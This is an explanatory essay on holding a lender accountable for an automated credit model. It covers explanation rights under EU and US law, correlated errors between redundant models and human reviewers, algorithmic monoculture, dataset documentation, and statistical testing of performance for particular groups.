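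If the lender had used a different rule for this applicant, it would have no practical way to produce a proof that passes. Everyone has to check against the same *c*, so the lender must post *c* somewhere public where it can't quietly replace it. If the rule includes a random choice, the lender must also fix the source of the randomness in advance. Otherwise, it could keep drawing until it got the result it wanted.

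The method proves only that the lender applied the same rule to every applicant. The 300 self-employed applicants refused over the monthly income error would all have received valid proofs, because only *x* was wrong, not the rule. A discriminatory rule would also pass if the lender applied it consistently. Producing the proofs takes much more computation than running the model, so the method is more practical for a small credit model than for a large neural network. A lender can use it to answer an applicant who suspects a secret second rule, but still needs records and a complaints process for everyone else.

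### What the law requires

Laws described as giving a "right to explanation" differ in what they require and who can enforce it. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, Article 22 lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets them obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

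The leading case on what this information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy enough. The company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should receive much more, including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores so that she could check her own.

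The Court ruled in February 2025 that people can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. It held that a complex formula alone wouldn't be enough, but suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). That forum can then examine material that the public can't, as in the last step of Kroll and colleagues' procedure.

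The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a separate right. *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's current text, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

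It isn't clear whether anyone can use this right yet. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It didn't postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter, so the right formally began in August. But the postponed provisions include those that classify systems as high-risk, and a company could argue that Article 86 applies to no systems until they take effect. The amended Act also exempts many systems that are on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

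This uncertainty wouldn't matter much to the lender if it operated in the EU. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR covers the lender's fully automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the GDPR right may limit Article 86's practical effect. Article 86 could matter more where an employee makes the final decision using a score.

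Buying explanation software doesn't establish that a company complies with the EU AI Act. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten common explanation methods on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then compared the ratings with the Act's requirements. They warn that their scores can help engineers choose a method but don't prove legal compliance.

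The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, is more specific about consumer loans. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. This comes close to what the applicant with the wrong income needs, because it gives them a way to reach someone who can change the result as well as an explanation.

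US law has long required lenders to send adverse action notices when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The notice must also name the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance, so the applicant knows where to complain. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars warning that a complex model was no excuse for vague reasons. It withdrew them in May 2025, but the Act and the regulation still require specific reasons.

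State laws can add duties, and they change quickly. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have given people refused loans the reasons and a way to appeal, but the state postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. Lenders there need to check the current text.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has a guideline on models, E-23, that takes effect on 1 May 2027. The supervisor expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, assign responsibility for them and manage their risks, including the risks of models bought from suppliers. The guideline makes banks accountable to their supervisor but gives no rights to the applicants they refuse.

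### How accountability fails

A common failure is to blame someone who had no real control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame, which protects the company that designed or deployed the system.

The lender could do this without meaning to. Suppose it responds to the regulator by having one employee sign off on every decision. That leaves about a minute for each application, so the employee will mostly approve whatever the model recommends. The employee's name would be on every refusal, but the people who chose the model, set the threshold and decided the staffing would have more control over the outcome.

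Disclosure can also fail because nobody can act on it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, recommends a two-step process in which people first request an explanation and can then complain to an authority if the explanation suggests a breach. BEUC campaigns for consumers and wants strong rights for them, but its reasoning is sound. An explanation that shows a mistake is of little use if nobody has to correct it, and people can't make a good complaint if they don't know what went wrong.

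Even a forum may not be enough to hold a company to account. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer adequate information. The decision became final and enforceable, but when she tried to enforce it, the City of Vienna refused, saying the company had already done enough, although it had given her nothing further since the ruling. In February 2025, more than five years after she had won, the case was still going and the company had faced no consequence.

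The lender's most likely failure is that it is responsible for decisions but the model's developer holds the evidence. The lender has the application forms and refusal letters, while the developer has the old versions of the model, the training records and perhaps the logs. If the regulator asks why refusals rose in April, the lender may not even know that the developer updated the model that month.

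EU law partly addresses this problem. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision when another company draws strongly on it. The firm that calculated the score then has duties to the person too, and can't leave them all to a lender that doesn't know how the score works. As Sovrano and colleagues describe it, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation and give the organizations that use their systems instructions on capabilities, limitations and how to interpret outputs. Those organizations will then explain decisions to the people affected. The duties on providers are among those postponed to December 2027 for credit scoring.

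Until then, the lender mostly depends on its contract, which should require the developer to keep every version of the model that has made decisions, give notice before an update, and supply records and technical help within a fixed number of days. The contract should also cover what happens if the developer goes out of business, for example by having a third party hold copies of the model. A developer may resist these terms because they cost money and expose trade secrets. If it does, the lender should treat the missing evidence as a reason not to buy the model, since a forum may count that against the lender. The tribunal did this to Air Canada, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts have also penalized parties for unreasonable record-keeping.

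### What would satisfy the applicant and the regulator

The lender can test its arrangements on past refusals. It could pick 20 at random from the past year, including some from before the developer's last update, and ask someone outside the lending department to pursue each one as the applicant would. For every refusal, that person should be able to reach the named party, obtain the record, have the version of the model that was used rerun, and get a decision from someone with the power to change the outcome.

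Suppose 17 of the reruns reproduce the original result and three can't go ahead because the developer deleted the old version. If that version was in use for two months, it decided about 20,000 applications, and the lender can't properly account for any of them. The test is much less useful for estimating how often the model is wrong, because a random sample of 20 would miss a fault that affected 1% of refusals about 82% of the time.

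The lender should also look at the outcomes of real complaints. If 500 people contested their refusals in a year and reviewers reversed none of them, the more likely explanation is that the reviewers can't or won't overrule the model, though the model may instead be very accurate. To find out, the lender could add a few test complaints in which the recorded income is plainly wrong and see whether the reviewers notice.

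To satisfy the regulator, the lender needs to accept in writing that it is responsible for the refusals, whatever its contract with the developer says, and to show that it can produce the developer's records on request.

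## When the demand is for redundancy

The lender's operations manager asked to see why the model approves each loan, but wanted to stop bad loans before the money went out. Even a faithful explanation wouldn't do that. It might correctly show that the model approved a loan because of a high income, when an employee had typed an extra zero into the income field. Someone would have to compare the figure with a payslip to notice the error, and they could do that without the explanation.

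People in the manager's position tend to ask for explanations because they depend on a single opaque system, and understanding it looks like their only protection. Redundancy can also protect them, by adding a second component, person or procedure that catches an error or takes over when the first fails. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures, without anyone needing to know which program was wrong or why.

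### A spare, a check and a person

A lender that wants redundancy may need a backup system for outages, a second system built differently to catch design errors, or a person who can review decisions and take over. A lender that has one of these can easily mistake it for another.

A spare can be an exact copy of the model. If the developer's data centre loses power, a copy running elsewhere keeps making decisions. But the copy would have refused the same 300 self-employed applicants because of the monthly income error. Spares work well for machine parts because they often wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that spares don't automatically work as well for software, which fails because of faults in its design.

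Even for outages, a backup helps only if it doesn't depend on the same supplier as the main system. In April 2026, a UK parliamentary committee criticized the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under its rules for critical suppliers that year, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

A check for design errors must differ from the model in its data, its method or the information it receives. There must also be a safe default for when their results differ. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if their outputs did not match. The lender could similarly hold the payment until someone has looked at the file, although this delays some good loans.

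A person can do things that neither system can, such as phoning an employer, but people are the slowest and most expensive of these backups. It therefore helps to know how many errors a second system would leave for them to catch.

### How often two systems are wrong together

Suppose the lender buys a second model to check the first, and each gets a fraction *p* of applications wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability *p*². With an error rate of 5%, that is 0.25%, or 25 of the month's 10,000 applications.

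This is usually too optimistic, because some applications are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed the mathematics of such coincident errors. Let θ be the chance that a system gets a particular application wrong. If the two systems find the same applications hard but otherwise err independently, the chance that both get this one wrong is θ². Averaged over all applications, that gives:

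mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The mean of θ is *p*, so the first term on the right is the rate of shared errors under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between applications. It is zero only if every application is equally hard, and otherwise it raises the rate of shared errors.

Say 90% of the lender's applications are easy, with an error chance of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with an error chance of 0.41. Each system is still wrong 5% of the time:

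| Applications | Number a month | Chance of error (θ) | Expected errors by the model | Expected errors by both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 0.41 | 410 | 168.1 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.05 on average | 500 | 169 |

The lender can expect 169 shared errors, nearly seven times as many as if the systems' errors were independent. Almost all of them are among the hard applications, which might come from people with irregular incomes. Because each system can only approve or refuse, two wrong systems always agree, so nothing draws attention to these cases.

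The check is still worth having. The two systems would disagree on about 662 applications a month, and the model would be wrong on half of them. The manager's two employees can read 840 files a month, so they could review every disagreement. If they always decided correctly, the month's errors would fall from 500 to 169. If they read 840 files at random instead, they would come across only about 42 of the 500 errors.

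A check that tends to fail on different applications from the model does much better. Suppose it also has an error chance of 0.41 on a tenth of applications and 0.01 on the rest, but its hard tenth doesn't overlap with the model's. The expected number of shared errors is then 9, fewer than under independence. It therefore makes sense to look for a check whose weaknesses differ from the model's, even if it is no more accurate overall.

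### Evidence that systems fail together

Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that used simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

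The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 we would expect from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so attending the same university didn't explain them. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several of the same mistakes as others.

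The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs and that it didn't mean the method never works. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what was done in the experiment. The result does show that keeping developers apart isn't enough to make their errors independent.

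More recent studies have found the same problem in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Buying the two most accurate models may therefore be a poor way to get a second opinion.

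Voting among many models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is:

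*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

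Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and any mistakes in the answer key would add to it. Still, a system that only chooses among the models' answers can't be right when every answer is wrong. Before paying for a third model, the lender could take past loans whose outcomes it knows and count how many all three would have got wrong.

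Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the researchers read that activity in another way. Changing families may achieve so little because the formula includes the models' own error rates as well as the correlation.

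The lender's invented figures imply a correlation of about 0.30, which is similar to these measurements. Credit models that work from tables of numbers may behave differently from language models, so the lender should measure its own two systems. It can do this because their errors are common enough to count. But where lives depend on failures being extremely rare, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently.

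### When many lenders use the same model

Applicants have a backup if they can try another lender, but not if the developer has sold the same model to every lender in town. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this problem by dividing how often every system fails the same person by how often that would happen if the failures were unrelated. Two lenders whose systems had the error rates in the table above would score 169/25, or about 6.8.

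In tests on credit and census data, models that shared training data generally scored higher on this measure than models trained on separate samples. Both groups had about the same overall accuracy, so accuracy figures alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. On image tasks, the models trained from scratch failed the same people most often.

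Sharing a model can also harm the firms that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. An algorithm ranks candidates slightly more accurately than either firm's own staff, so each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet the two may hire worse people overall than if both had relied on their staff. With a shared ranking, the firm that hires second takes the next name on a list that may be wrong, whereas its own staff would have judged the remaining candidates independently. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

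The harm to individuals is more disputed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. But Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm takes anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, people have a better chance with varied algorithms. Lending is closer to this case, because the lender approves everyone who reaches its 85% threshold, so the hiring results don't readily apply to loans. Varied models would lead to more approvals, but some of the extra loans would go to people who couldn't repay.

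Using several different models may not be enough to prevent this. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had chosen applicants at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for the job.

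### People as the backup

A person may be a better check than another model if people make different mistakes. Kohli estimated that panels of people contained between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as panels of models. The estimate is rough because it treats people as interchangeable, and it doesn't cover people who can see a model's answer before giving their own.

People who can see a machine's answer are prone to automation bias, which means they tend to accept the answer without checking it properly. The way the lender organizes the work can make this worse. An employee who reads 20 randomly chosen files a day will see about one error, and after weeks of agreeing with the model they may start to skim. If they read only the files where the two systems disagree, the model will be wrong about half the time, which gives them a reason to stay alert. The lender can also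 ask them to decide before they see either system's answer. Researchers have tested whether showing reviewers an explanation helps, since an explanation could also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Taking over completely is much harder than reviewing. In a month with 21 working days, about 476 applications arrive each day. At 20 files per person, the lender would need 24 trained employees to replace the model during an outage, and the manager has two. A realistic plan would have those two handle the most urgent applications and tell the other applicants to expect a delay.

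Employees also need practice. Loan officers who only confirm a model's decisions gradually lose the skill of making their own, and new officers may never learn it. The lender could have each officer decide ten applications a week without the model's help. This takes time from other work, but it keeps officers ready for an outage and gives the lender independent decisions to compare with the model's.

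Financial regulators became openly doubtful about human review in 2026. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that people in the industry had told the Bank of England that human review wasn't keeping up with the growing use of AI. The industry may have had an interest in less supervision, but officials expressed similar doubts. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, thought retaining overall accountability was more important.

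Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that relying on a person to check every action an AI agent takes on its own was "unlikely to be realistic" (quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). She also warned that agents that respond in similar ways could make markets more volatile in a crisis, which is the problem of correlated errors on a larger scale. The lender's model isn't an agent, but the same arithmetic applies to any promise that a person will check all 10,000 decisions.

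### Choosing a safeguard

Each safeguard protects against different failures, so the lender will probably want more than one:

| Safeguard | Most useful for | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | Errors nobody has thought of | Buying or building it, and reading about 662 files a month | Cases that both models get wrong |
| Simple rule | Known errors, such as wrong income figures | Little to write, but delays some good loans | Errors nobody has thought of |
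| Random sampling by people | Estimating the error rate and finding new kinds of error | Two employees to read 840 files a month | Almost all individual errors |
| Manual fallback | Outages | Keeping enough trained staff in practice | Errors while the model is running |

A simple rule is the easiest check to start with. A second model that received the same monthly incomes could have refused the same 300 self-employed applicants. A rule that compared each recorded income with a tax return would have held all 300 for review, though it is far too crude to decide who should get a loan.

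A second system used to cost roughly as much as the first, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program. If the same model writes every version, though, the versions may contain the same mistakes. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

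Financial firms already combine several safeguards. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, lists safeguards that firms reported in a 2025 industry survey, including alerts, backup systems, limits on what the AI can do, and kill switches. The list doesn't show how many errors these safeguards catch.

### Testing the safeguard with known errors

The lender can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the safeguard catches. It could prepare 100 files that the model wrongly approves and mix them into the normal work without telling the reviewers which ones they are. One person should keep the list and make sure no money goes out on these files. The lender should also count how many sound loans the safeguard stops, because a reviewer who stops everything would catch every planted error.

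The result depends heavily on which errors are planted. In the lender's example, the second model would catch about 99% of the first model's errors on easy applications but only 59% of those on hard ones. If the lender planted errors only in easy applications, it would conclude that the check was nearly perfect. Of the first model's real errors, 82% are on hard applications, so a realistic set of 100 would contain 18 errors on easy applications and 82 on hard ones, and the check would catch about 66. With only 100 files, a result of 66 is consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 75%. Past defaults are a good source of realistic cases, though some borrowers default because of bad luck that no system could have predicted.

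The lender has no such record for refusals. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accepted both claims, they had certainly made the same error.

The lender could submit an application to both of its systems, then resubmit it with a missed payment added. If both systems refuse the better application and approve the worse one, they share a mistake. This test gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes, because it misses cases where both systems refuse a reliable applicant both times.

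None of these tests covers an outage. To test for one, the lender should switch the model off on an ordinary morning and count how many applications its staff can decide by noon.

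## When the demand is for diverse training data

The community group that wrote to the lender wanted to know how many of the past loans in the training data went to newcomers. The branch manager in the farming district had a similar question. Both are asking "Was it trained on cases like ours?", and a full answer has three parts:

- who is in the data, such as how many newcomers received loans
- how accurate their labels are, a label being the outcome recorded for each example, such as whether the borrower repaid
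- how well the system performs for them, such as how often it misjudges newcomers

People tend to ask who is in the data, but they usually care most about performance.

### Presence and performance

A model can perform badly for a well-represented group if the recorded facts are poor predictors for its members. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that widely used US credit scores predict default less accurately for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files are sparse, not because of how the scoring models fitted the data. If a lender added more loans to people with sparse files to its training data, each new example would still contain little to learn from. The lender might do better to add a new kind of information, such as rent payment records.

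Labels can also be wrong for one group. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that selected US patients for extra care. The data included Black patients, but the developer used each patient's medical costs as the label, as a stand-in for their needs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

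The lender has a different problem, because it has labels only for the applicants it approved. If its staff used to approve only newcomers with permanent jobs, its records contain no evidence about newcomers on short contracts.

A model can also perform well for people who are missing from its training data, if the patterns it learned from others hold for them too. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How Multilingual Is Multilingual BERT?*, trained a language model to identify parts of speech using labelled examples in Urdu alone. It was 91% accurate in Hindi, which is closely related but uses a different script. When trained on English examples instead, it was only about 49% accurate in Japanese. The model's earlier training text included all four languages, so only the labelled examples in Hindi and Japanese were missing. The lender can't tell from a count of newcomers alone which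 of these results to expect.

### Documenting the data

The usual starting point is a written description of the dataset. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, lists the data's source, collection method, quality and gaps among the topics it can cover. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a standard form in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, which uses it suits and who maintains it.

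Bender and Friedman (2018) designed a similar form for text in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. The form covers the varieties of language in the data, who the speakers or writers were, and who labelled their words. The labellers matter because someone unfamiliar with a dialect may misread it.

A datasheet could reveal that all of the lender's past loans came from city branches, or that the records ended before most newcomers arrived. It can't show how the model performs, and its quality depends on the effort of whoever fills it in. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 documented datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Creators had completed every suggested section for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads. They wrote least in the section on considerations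 for using the data, which covers biases and limitations.

### Counting combinations

Suppose the training data contains 50,000 loans, including 1,500 to newcomers and 2,500 to self-employed people. Although both numbers look adequate, we would expect only 75 loans to self-employed newcomers if the two characteristics are unrelated. There could be far fewer if the lender used to turn most of them away.

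The number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute. Ten attributes produce 1,024 combinations, with about 49 loans each on average. Fifteen produce 32,768, with about 1.5 loans each.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2019) presents algorithms that search for the broadest combinations of attributes with fewer than a chosen number of examples. If there are too few self-employed newcomers, the developer gets that one result instead of a long list that also includes those under 30, those in the north, and so on. Someone who knows the business still has to decide which gaps matter and how many examples are enough. The method works only for attributes in the records, so it can't find a shortage of people paid at harvest if the records contain only annual income.

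### Testing performance for one group

The lender tests its model on 2,000 past loans with known outcomes, none of which the developer used in training. The model predicts the wrong outcome for 100 of the loans, or 5%. Forty of the loans went to borrowers with little credit history, and the model is wrong about four of those, or 10%.

Four errors are too few to show that the group fares worse. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true error rate. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, the limits are:

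(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For four errors in 40 cases, the interval runs from about 4% to 23%, so the group's true error rate could be slightly below the 5% average or more than four times that average.

If the lender doubled the sample and found eight errors in 80 cases, the interval would be about 5.2% to 18.5%, which just excludes 5%. Even if the true error rate is 10%, though, a sample of 80 has only a slightly better than even chance of containing enough errors to exclude 5%.

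A safer plan is to collect enough cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that would matter. If *p*₀ is the 5% average and *p*₁ is the group's true error rate, the number needed is roughly:

(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

| Group's true error rate | Cases needed in total | Cases beyond the first 40 | Loans to sample at random to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
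| 7% | 1,030 | 990 | 49,500 |
| 8% | 480 | 440 | 22,000 |
| 10% | 185 | 145 | 7,250 |
| 15% | 53 | 13 | 650 |

The lender therefore needs about 145 more cases to find out whether the model is wrong twice as often for this group. If the model is doing well and makes only nine errors in the resulting 185 cases, the interval would be about 2.6% to 9%, which rules out an error rate of 10%.

People with little credit history make up only 2% of the test set, so it makes sense to search for their files instead of sampling at random. The lender should also decide in advance how many files to include. If it keeps adding cases and stops as soon as the interval excludes 5%, it is more likely to raise a false alarm. Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 95% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one, even if the model treats every group equally well.

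The kind of error also matters. The community group would worry about reliable borrowers whom the model refuses, and the head of lending about bad loans it approves. The test set can reveal only some of the wrong refusals, because everyone in it got a loan. The lender could learn about the people it normally refuses by approving a small random sample of them and accepting some losses.

### Gender Shades

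*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known test of this kind, examined commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built a new one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

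Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women it was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Results for women alone or for darker-skinned people alone would have understated the problem. The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to put IBM's true error rate between about 29% and 41%. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the companies' training data to show that the software failed, but without access to it they couldn't prove why.

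*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had released new versions. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon, which the first study hadn't covered, had a rate of 31.4%. The contrast suggests that publishing results for named products put pressure on the companies, though they may have improved their software for other reasons too. In June 2020, during protests over police violence in the US, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

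### Medical images

All three parts of the question matter in diagnosing skin disease. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli et al., 2022) tested three algorithms on 656 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Each was worse at distinguishing malignant from benign conditions on dark skin than on light skin. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, one algorithm scored 0.72 for the lightest skin tones and 0.57 for the darkest.

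Further training on the diverse images closed the gap between light and dark skin, so representation did help in this case. But dermatologists who diagnosed from the photographs were also less accurate on dark skin. Because dermatologists often supply the labels for such datasets, a developer could collect thousands more images of dark skin and still train the model on wrong diagnoses.

Newer systems still have this problem. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models for reading chest X-rays missed disease more often in marginalized groups, especially Black women. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that methods that reduced such gaps on data from one source often didn't reduce them on data from other sources. A hospital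 that buys a model therefore needs to test it on its own patients, just as the lender should test a model on its own applicants.

### Recognizing unfamiliar cases

To check whether a particular application is unusual, which tests by group don't show, the developer can measure how far it lies from those in the training data. A simple version measures the distance from the average past application, allowing for how much each input varies and which inputs tend to rise and fall together. If the lender sent the most distant 1% to an employee, the employee would receive 100 files a month.

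A model may judge an unusual application correctly and an ordinary-looking one incorrectly. A farmer who earns $60,000 in two months and nothing in the other ten looks the same as a salaried worker if the form records only annual income. A newcomer who has never had a loan has no missed payments, so they may look like a careful borrower.

More complex detectors can fail in surprising ways. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. The lender should check that a detector flags real farm and newcomer applications before relying on it.

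### Tracing an output to training examples

Feature attribution scores the inputs to a decision, whereas training-data attribution scores the examples that shaped the model. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for 50,000 loans would mean training 50,000 models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Removing training example *i* changes the model's error on a test case by approximately:

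(1/*n*) *g*ₜᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *g*ₜ and *g*ᵢ describe how small changes in the model's parameters affect the error on the test case and on example *i*. *H* describes the curvature of the average training error with respect to the parameters. A large positive value means that removing the example would make the prediction worse.

The developer could use this to find the past loans that did most to lower a newcomer's estimated chance of repayment. If most of them were defaults at one branch that closed in a recession, the lender would have good reason to question the refusal. But the approximation is less dependable for complex models. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that it was fairly accurate for shallow neural networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

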